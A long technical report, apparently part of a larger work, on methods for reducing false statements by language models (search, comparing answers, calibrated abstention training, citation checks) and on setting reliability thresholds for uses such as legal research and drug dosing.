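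For someone who has no professional to ask, the fair comparison is between the model and the sources they would otherwise use. A person wondering at midnight whether two medicines are safe together might ask a relative or trust the first website that comes up. A model could improve on those sources without being fit to replace a pharmacist. Whether human fallibility is relevant to AGI is a separate question that depends on what general intelligence requires.

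Researchers could make a fair comparison by adapting the medical citation studies. They would give a model full access to the literature, have it write passages on topics that doctors have already covered, and mix these with passages from published papers. Two raters who don't know which is which would then apply Baethge and Jergas's categories. If the model's major error rate were well below the doctors' 8%, it would have outperformed people who had their sources available, coauthors and peer reviewers to catch mistakes, and a professional reputation to protect.

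## Methods that reduce false statements, and what they cost

Some methods reduce false statements by giving a model information it lacks. Others withhold doubtful answers from the user, and they nearly always withhold some correct answers too. A fair test has to count those lost correct answers, along with the time and money the method takes.

### Search and retrieval

Search works very well on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly with web access. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, it got about half right from memory. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so the score with search can hardly go any higher.

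Search also helps with facts that have changed since a model's training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, from football transfers to drug labels. Turning on search made the models they tested 27 to 42 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a claim was still true. With search, the models answered open questions correctly 86% to 95% of the time.

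Many of the remaining errors arose because the model didn't read the pages it had found. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, didn't open any pages in 54% of the cases where it used its own search tool. Asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In a controlled version of the test with seven model configurations, 6.4% of the answers based only on search snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened.

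Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others, so this gap doesn't prove that reading prevents errors. A further test makes that explanation more likely. On 50 claims about sports, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, each time without opening a page. When Walters and colleagues put the page in the prompt, it made no such errors. The smaller qwen3-8b still made eight, down from 16. In the qwen3-8b failures whose internal computation they examined, the new club ranked above the old one for part of the computation but fell below it in the final layers.

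Searching takes time and money, and it adds little accuracy on questions a model can already answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) included a set of questions on which every model scored at least 98.5% without searching. On questions beyond the models' knowledge, search raised accuracy to 83% for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast but only to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benefit depends on the model and its search tool, so a buyer should test the two together.

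### Comparing several answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in their 2024 paper. The system asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same answer count as one. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum over all groups:

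H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the target of the drug sotorasib, and its answers are grouped by meaning. If all ten agree, the entropy H is 0. If eight name KRAS G12C and two name G12D, H is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The system withholds or flags the answer when H is above a cutoff. Without the grouping, a model that phrased one correct answer in ten ways would look completely unsure.

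*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance. In later studies of other confidence measures, the best score for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

Generating several answers multiplies the computation by the number of answers, and comparing them adds more. The method also can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

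### What the *Nature* experiment found

Kalai and colleagues used a very simple version of this method to study why developers might not adopt it. Each of four models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then compared its two answers to each question. The system returned the first answer if the two agreed and abstained if they didn't.

They scored the results with no penalty for errors, which is plain accuracy, and with a penalty of one point. They then repeated the test with an "open rubric", which means that the prompt stated the scoring rule. Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it:

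| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

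By plain accuracy, the check made every model look worse. A developer who competes on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave it out, even though it prevented many errors. Subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which shows what the check did when the prompt didn't state a rule:

| Model | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Error rate among answers | Correct answers lost |
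|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% | 8% |

With a one-point penalty for errors, the check improved all four scores whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the penalty reversed the result. Stating the rule helps when errors carry no penalty. The model is then instructed to make its best guess, so the system can use the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining. The check then raises accuracy slightly, and a developer no longer has to choose between a good accuracy score and fewer errors.

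Models that had no check also improved when the only change was to state the scoring rule in the prompt, including what abstaining was worth. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, though Gemini's rose by only 0.03.

At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero. The check helped at these penalties too, but it probably isn't enough for the strictest uses. When the prompt stated no rule, Gemini with the check got 61% right and 9% wrong. At a penalty of 9, those results would give a score of 0.61 − 9 × 0.09, or about −0.20.

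The experiment cost $2,778.56 across four models and five settings, or about 3 cents per question for two answers and a comparison. That is a small expense when the question is about a legal citation, but it would be expensive for a free chatbot with a billion users.

Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely state a confidence threshold, which limits what open rubrics can show about ordinary use. Someone asking about a drug dose doesn't add "answer only if you are 99% sure", so the model has to infer how much an error would matter. A company that builds a product on a model can put the threshold in the model's instructions, but this helps only if the model follows it.

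The four frontier models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but smaller models may not. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered it by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right. A jump in abstentions may therefore be a reaction to the wording of an instruction rather than to the threshold.

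A product can also apply the threshold outside the model. It gets a confidence score for each answer, adjusts the scores using questions with known answers, and withholds any answer that scores below the threshold. This method beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon adjusted the scores on one collection of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse than the instruction at 75%. It is safer to adjust the scores on questions from the task the product will be used for.

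### Training models to abstain or state their confidence

Developers can try to train a model to abstain rather than invent an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If correct answers score 1 and everything else scores −1, the model learns nothing from a set of responses containing only invented answers and abstentions, because they all score the same. *TruthRL* (2025) scores abstentions 0, so training favors them over invented answers.

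Rewarding a model too much for abstaining makes it decline questions it could have answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) reports that methods that explicitly train abstention still produce excessive refusals and lower overall accuracy.

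A fixed penalty also suits only one level of risk. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried putting a threshold in the prompt and varying it during training, but the model's refusals didn't respond to it. They had more success training a model to state a probability p with each answer. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, one of the rewards they used is:

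reward = v − (p − v)²

Under this scoring rule, a model that states confidence p in an answer with a true probability q of being right earns 2pq − p² on average, which is highest when p equals q. For example, if the model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. The average reward also rises with q, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

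Wu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Letting it withhold low-confidence answers raised its ratio of right to wrong answers about 2.2-fold on a hard mathematics test, compared with 1.2-fold for GPT-5. Both figures assume that the paper reports natural logarithms. On SimpleQA, the model's confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This calibration makes its warnings more useful, but a user would still get few correct answers from it.

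*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why training with a threshold in the prompt had failed. The usual algorithm subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses to a question are right and half are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong response is 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and if it is 9, they are 1 and −9. After the rescaling, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the model can't learn from them that one error was worse than the other.

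They removed the division and reduced the largest rewards to keep training stable. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way.

Its accuracy still fell well short of the 90% target on average, and the results were much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, a larger model that He and colleagues trained missed the target by an average of 37 percentage points, almost the same as with ordinary training. The model did withhold more wrong answers, but it got only 8% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and most of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

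### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A detector that measures a model's internal activity as the model writes a single answer avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) compare the activity for key words in the question with that for key words in the answer. They expect the two to be less closely related when the model is making something up. Their method needs no training.

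Across four sets of questions and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the method's AUROC was on average about 29% higher than that of the best other method that needs only one answer (a relative gain, such as from 0.60 to 0.77). The method also had an AUROC about 3% higher than the best method that compares several answers, and it took 51% less computing time.

Such detectors need access to the network's internal activity, which the developers of ChatGPT and Claude have but their customers don't. A detector can also work well on the questions its designers used and badly on others. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened, and others in which models were internally confident in false answers. If nothing in the network distinguishes a false answer from a true one, no detector of this kind can catch it.

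### Checking citations automatically

A program can look up each reference in a bibliographic database and compare the details, which takes only a query or two per reference.

Giving the model a search tool is a less reliable way to get these details right. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), three models with search tools wrote reference entries for scientific papers. They searched for 97% of the entries. When they searched, they got 84% of the details right, but only 65% for recent papers. Errors in the author or year strongly predicted errors in the journal and DOI, which suggests that models sometimes replaced the whole entry with one for a different paper. A program that checks only whether the reference exists would accept that entry, so it also needs to check that the entry matches the paper the writer meant. The searches also took a lot of computation,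 with GPT-5 consulting a median of 50 sources per entry and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consulting 10.

Database checks can't do much about real sources that don't support the claims citing them. In Fan and colleagues' tests on research questions, deleting every claim with a wrong or nonexistent source would only cut the failure rate with search from 53% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 30% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

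To catch the remaining false statements, a second model can read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. It should read the full text rather than just search snippets. An automatic judge built by Fan and colleagues that reads the full text agreed with human checkers on 88% of claims, compared with 82% for an older judge that saw only snippets. Their searches cost about 11 cents for roughly 120 claims, not counting the model that read the results. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search made models better at finding and correcting hallucinations, usually by more than extra reasoning did.

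### Answering only from a fixed store

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a question database combined with a calculator, an extreme example of a system that answers only from a fixed store. A more useful version might hold a hospital's approved drug doses. A language model would only match the user's question to an entry, and the system would display that entry exactly as the pharmacists wrote it, or a message that there was none.

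Matching questions to stored entries removes invented doses but not every error. The model could match a question about a child to the entry for adults, or the entry could be out of date. Staff have to write and maintain the entries, and the system can't answer questions they didn't anticipate. Published measurements of such systems are hard to find, so a hospital would have to run its own test, focusing on wrong matches and questions the store doesn't cover.

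### Can a model simply admit that it's unsure?

To explain why the best models still hallucinate, Yona and colleagues argue in a position paper for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, that developers have reduced errors mainly by teaching models more facts. Models have improved much less at telling what they know from what they don't, and Yona and colleagues suspect that this ability has a limit.

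They distinguish discrimination, a model's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, from calibration, since a calibrated model may still lack this ability. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. This loss, which they call the "utility tax", was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

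One proposal is for models to answer and say how sure they are, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Its proponents, like Kim and colleagues, would count only confident errors as hallucinations. They say a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, which they define by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. They argue that this should be achievable because the model needs information only about itself, not about the world.

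Their diagnosis fits Anthropic's results on AA-Omniscience, where newer models got many more questions right but still gave wrong answers to about half of the rest instead of declining. It fits Google's results less well, because Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right and only 2% to 5% of its answers were wrong. To measure how many correct answers it gave up by declining, testers would have to make it answer every question. If it then got 60% right, it would have been giving up at most a quarter of its correct answers, a much smaller share than in the simulation.

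The *Nature* experiment suggests that a model can moderately reduce its errors while losing fairly few correct answers. Comparing two answers cut the error rate among the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave by more than half and lost 14% of its correct answers. The loss may well rise steeply as the target error rate approaches zero, but the AUROC figures behind the argument come largely from older models such as GPT-4, so they don't establish a permanent limit. Yona and colleagues also rely on proofs that hallucination is inevitable, which don't apply to a system that can decline to answer.

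Many confident errors would remain even if models expressed their uncertainty. The comparison of two answers missed about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these pairs must have agreed by chance, and more samples would reveal the disagreement. In the other cases, the model would keep giving the same false answer and could truthfully say it was confident. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such cases "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. These mistakes can still do harm, for example if a patient gets the wrong dose.

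Hedged errors can do harm too. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer from people who ignore warnings. A hedge is most useful to someone who can follow it up, such as a researcher looking for leads. It is much less useful if the answer is entered in a form with no space to note uncertainty, or if another program acts on the answer.

Yona and colleagues also argue that search makes self-knowledge more important, because a model has to decide when to search and which results to trust. The evidence supports the point about trust better than the one about when to search. In the BibTeX study, GPT-5 skipped the search for only 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85% of their details right, so it seems to have had some ability to tell when it could rely on memory. For recent papers, the models nearly always searched and still got a third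 of the details wrong. Luna also searched for PayPal's chief executive, but failed because it stopped at a snippet.

### Which method suits which error

| Error | Method to try first | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact, or the fact has changed | Search, with the relevant page in the context | Errors in the page, and answers that still follow the model's memory |
| The model guesses, and its guesses vary | Comparing several answers | Errors it repeats, and some lost correct answers |
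| The model gives the same false answer every time | Search or a database | Errors in the outside source |
| The model invents a reference | Database lookup | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| A real source doesn't support the claim | A second model that reads the full text, and a person for important claims | Errors that the second model and the person both miss |
| The user wants leads and can check them | Training the model to state its confidence | Confident errors |
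| A mistake would be dangerous, and the questions are predictable | A fixed store of approved answers | Wrong matches, outdated entries and many unanswered questions |

Most organizations buy access to a model, so they can add search, database lookups and comparisons of several answers, but they can't read the model's internal activity. Combined methods should catch more errors if they fail in different ways. Comparing several answers and reading internal activity both rely on signs of uncertainty, so both will tend to miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Combining either one with search or a database lookup should catch more errors than combining the two with each other.

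## Deciding whether a system is reliable enough for a given use

Search, repeated answers and citation checks all lower a system's error rate, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining errors are few enough for the job. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which people will use the system, and evidence from those conditions. "This chatbot is 95% accurate" has none of these. A claim such as "This version gives nurses a wrong adult dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers" defines the failure and describes the use, and a hospital can then collect the evidence.

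### A standard with six requirements

A workable standard would ask for the following:

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Few answers are wrong, and the system answers enough questions to be useful | Measure the error rate among answers, and coverage, on questions from the job |
| It abstains more when errors cost more | Ask the same questions with different penalties for errors |
| A reader can trace each claim to a source | Count how many claims the cited passage supports |
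| It gives the same answer to repeated and reworded questions | Ask each question several times in several wordings |
| Its users know which subjects and dates it covers | Ask questions just outside those limits |
| Someone finds and corrects the remaining errors | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch |

Error rate and coverage should be considered together because either is easy to improve alone. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and abstains or refers the question to a person. That makes sense for safety, but a system that declined every question would score perfectly by this measure.

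Traceable claims can still be false, but a reviewer can check them much faster.

Test results apply only within limits of subject and date. A hospital that tested a system on adult doses has learned very little about how reliable it is on children's doses. Results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model, which can happen without the customer doing anything. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, then withdrew it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so customers who had tested the older model were now using one they hadn't tested.

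Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, so testing each one separately could miss the problem. Planting errors in real work tests the whole arrangement, including the reviewer. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66% and 90%.

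How reliable a system must be depends partly on whether someone reviews its output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It could be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

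### How the stakes change the verdict

In Artificial Analysis' results, Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 closed-book questions, and abstains on the other 9. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the system scores 79 − 12L. That is 67 when L is 1, 43 when L is 3, and −29 when L is 9. The score is zero when L is about 6.6, and for any larger L people would be better off with a system that never answered.

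A system can avoid this by abstaining more as the stakes rise. Suppose it withheld its 30 least confident answers, and 10 of those were wrong:

| Behavior | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| More cautious | 59 | 2 | 39 | 57 | 53 | 41 |

The cautious system gives 20 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones than the other system. It scores lower when the penalty for an error is 1 point and higher when the penalty is 3 or 9, so no fixed level of caution suits every use.

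The example assumes a fairly good confidence signal, with an AUROC of at least about 0.79. Yona and colleagues reported an average of about 0.79 for semantic entropy, so the assumption is optimistic but plausible.

When testers raise the penalty for wrong answers, they should look for a lower error rate among the answers given as well as more abstentions. A system could abstain more by withholding answers at random, but its remaining answers would be no more reliable than before.

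### Whether a system is right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change the names, wording or layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were writing the test.

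Eighteen models answered each question six times without search or other tools. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used these results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 right answers out of 16. The top five averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93% on a single try but only 74% on the stricter measure.

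On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and about half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Consistency is therefore useful only if the error rate is also low.

The test is weak evidence about factual recall, because over half of the questions include an image and misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the question families without images, the top nine models got 83% to 97% right every time. Another 8% of wrong answers are closer to hallucination, with the model solving the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of its four human testers missed.

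Rabanser and colleagues studied consistency in longer tasks, such as browsing the web and handling airline customers' requests. They ran 15 models five times on each task, switching off random word selection where possible, but the results still varied from run to run. Across these models, released over about two years, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability.

Their newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, and consistency seems to have improved on easier tasks since then. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of families that a model got right every time rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2, and from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

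Results also depend on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's share fell from 81% to 63% when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort, so a company that tests a model at high effort and then switches to a cheaper setting needs to test it again.

### How errors add up in a long document

A report of 50 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no errors. Raising that chance to 95% would require each claim to have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

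Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in this way without evidence that failures are independent. In the 50-claim report, a 1% error rate means an average of half an error per report, however the errors are distributed. If no report contains more than one error, half of all reports contain one. If errors always occur together, perhaps because the system used the wrong source for everything, 1% of reports are wrong in every claim and the other 99% have no errors. The chance of an error-free report could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

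On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 59% of families. It did so in 86%, because its errors were concentrated in certain questions. Anyone who cares about whole documents should therefore count how many contain an error rather than estimate that number from the error rate per claim.

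### How many answers to check

Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a system's answers are wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of checking n answers without finding an error would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 answers, so finding no errors in 3,000 answers would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of answers needed is about 3 divided by the target error rate, so a target of 1 in 100 takes about 300.

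A single error raises the requirement from 3,000 answers to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The hospital should choose the sample size in advance, because testers who keep testing until the results look good will sometimes pass a bad system. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target, would have a 26% chance of failing the 3,000-answer test by making at least one error.

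A system that answers 60% of questions would need about 5,000 questions to produce 3,000 answers. Checking those answers at five minutes each, roughly the pace of the people who checked claims for Fan and colleagues, would take 250 hours. Checking short answers against a prepared key is faster, but the key must then have far fewer than one error per 1,000 questions. Tests often have many more errors than that. One of the two tests that Rabanser and colleagues used had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the other 26.

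The calculation also assumes that the sampled questions resemble the ones people will ask and are independent of one another. Three thousand questions about common drugs wouldn't establish the error rate for rare drugs, and 300 questions in ten wordings each don't count as 3,000 independent questions.

### What the law and the professions require

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must also state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A buyer should check whether the declared figure counts abstentions, since a system that declines almost every question could still be 95% accurate on the few it answers.

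The EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for accuracy. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. One advantage of this is that expectations rise as systems improve. But a system that is as good as its competitors can still be unsafe if they also perform poorly.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October they had published only one, on quality management.

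Many everyday uses will remain outside the accuracy rule. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that it applies to areas such as law enforcement, employment and education, where institutions already have some oversight, but not to general consumer advice or health information from a chatbot.

EU data protection law applies more widely, but only to information about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct errors. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator after ChatGPT falsely claimed that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The output included his full name and some true details of his life. Ireland's regulator is now handling the complaint. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen raises the prior question of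 whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the view in its *Generative AI third call for evidence* that a product's purpose determines whether its outputs need to be accurate. Accuracy matters less for a purely creative tool than for one that people rely on for information. A summary of a customer's documents must be both faithful to the documents and factually correct about the customer.

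But people don't always use a product for its stated purpose. Hummel's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) reported that a European taskforce expected that users would take ChatGPT's outputs as factual "regardless of their actual accuracy". According to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024), the taskforce concluded that OpenAI's transparency measures helped but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A company testing its own system should look at what its staff actually ask, because a label such as "for inspiration only" won't stop them from asking about the law.

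Using a tool with a very low error rate doesn't remove a lawyer's own duties to the court. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court, and require them to disclose binding decisions that go directly against their client if the other side hasn't. In 2024 the association advised that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

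Medical rules start from the harm a failure could do. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, defined three classes of software by the worst injury it could contribute to, and required more rigorous development for the higher classes. Under ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices, manufacturers estimate how likely and how severe each possible harm is, and set the acceptable level of risk themselves. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition, a legal form of traceability, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

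The US aviation regulator does set a numerical target, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb above, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers also have to rely on backup systems and on analyzing how each part can fail. Nobody can yet analyze a language model in that way, so extremely low error rates are much harder to establish for a model than for a conventional program.

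### Is any single threshold defensible?

No error rate is right for every use, so the standard specifies what to measure but lets the acceptable rate depend on the use. A universal limit of 1 error in 1,000 would rule out harmless uses such as collecting ideas for a talk, and a limit of 1 in 10 would permit dangerous ones. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes a similar approach, offering criteria for adjusting the Act's controls, such as human oversight, in proportion to the risk.

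Under a flexible standard, "appropriate" can come to mean whatever the system achieves. An organization can guard against this by writing down its numerical limits before it sees the test results. Ideally, the people whom errors would affect, or someone acting for them, should help set those limits.

People can agree on whether to use a system without agreeing on exactly how bad an error is. The system with 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones has a positive score as long as the penalty for an error is less than about 6.6 times the credit for a right answer. If one person thinks an error is twice as bad as a right answer is good, and another thinks it is five times as bad, both can prefer this system to one that never answers. If they say 5 and 10 instead, they would disagree, and could then focus their argument on that range.

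Li and colleagues object to relying on accuracy at all. They argue that an accurate answer can still mislead, for example by including only the facts that favor one side, and that more accurate systems encourage people to trust them too much and check less. They don't oppose improving accuracy, and neither point is a reason to accept more false statements. But the second point means that after each upgrade, an organization should measure again how many errors its reviewers catch.

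### Rare but severe errors

Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, each with a severity of 1, and another makes a single error with a severity of 100 in the same number of answers. The second has a far lower error rate, but the two are equally risky by the simple measure that Pan and colleagues give, which multiplies the probability of a failure by its average severity. If the single error is a fatal overdose, a hospital would consider the second system worse.

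Pan and colleagues note that AI agents' failures often vary widely in severity, with most harmless and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety separately, because a system that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could still have a good average.

The standard needs a separate limit for severe errors for the same reason. Testing that limit takes more work. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers contain a severe error, evaluators would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no severe errors.

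Testers can find many severe errors sooner by concentrating on conditions likely to produce them. For a system that gives drug doses, these conditions might include drugs with similar names, doses in micrograms instead of milligrams, and patients with kidney disease. The error rate in such a test doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, but a single recommendation of ten times the correct dose may be enough reason not to use the system.

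Limiting the damage can also be easier than preventing the error. A conventional program could reject any dose above the approved maximum, whatever the language model produced. This wouldn't catch a wrong dose within the limit, including one that was too low.

### Three uses with different stakes

The same system, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions, can pass for one use and fail for another. The penalties here are illustrative:

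| | Background notes | Legal research | Drug dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error that nobody catches | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Answering threshold | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Score | 67 | −29 | −11,909 |
| Verdict | Good enough | Good enough only for finding cases that a lawyer then reads | Not good enough |

A system that gets about 13% of answers wrong, and probably fewer on ordinary questions, is reliable enough for an analyst who wants background notes before a meeting. The analyst can look up whatever turns out to matter, and a test of 100 answers is enough to show roughly how often the system errs. The notes would not be reliable enough to paste into a published report, because readers would rely on every claim and nobody would have checked them.

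In legal research, whether a system is reliable enough depends on whether the lawyer checks its suggestions. Suppose the lawyer reads every case the system suggests, and a wrong suggestion wastes 5 minutes while a right one saves 20, even after the time spent reading it. An error then loses a quarter of the time that a right answer saves, and the answering threshold falls from 90% to 20%. The system should therefore offer many more doubtful suggestions than it would if nobody checked them.

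A filing needs much better checks. If the lawyer catches 90% of the wrong claims and deletes them, about 1.5% of the remaining claims are still wrong. A brief with 40 such claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. To reduce that chance to 5%, the lawyer would have to catch more than 99% of the errors. With a system that got only 2% of its claims wrong, catching 94% would be enough. A better system can partly make up for a less thorough reviewer, but it doesn't change the lawyer's duty to the court.

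The law firm also has to test for failures that an error rate doesn't measure. It could take finished cases in which its lawyers know the decisive precedents and count how many the system finds, including those that hurt the client. It should also ask about recently overruled decisions and about states or countries that the system's database doesn't cover. If the system finds nothing for those places, it should report that it lacks coverage, because "no relevant cases" could lead a lawyer to think that none exist.

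For drug doses, the system's error rate rules it out before consistency or traceability is considered. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a hospital that asked 1,000 questions a day would get about one wrong dose a day. If pharmacists caught 90% of those, one would reach a patient about every ten days. The hospital might accept that if the errors were all small, but not if some were tenfold overdoses.

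Abstaining can also be unsafe. If the system declines to give a dose, a pharmacist with time can look it up, but a doctor treating a child in cardiac arrest needs it within seconds. The hospital should therefore treat coverage of emergency drugs as a safety requirement too, and keep a printed chart or another backup that doesn't depend on the model.

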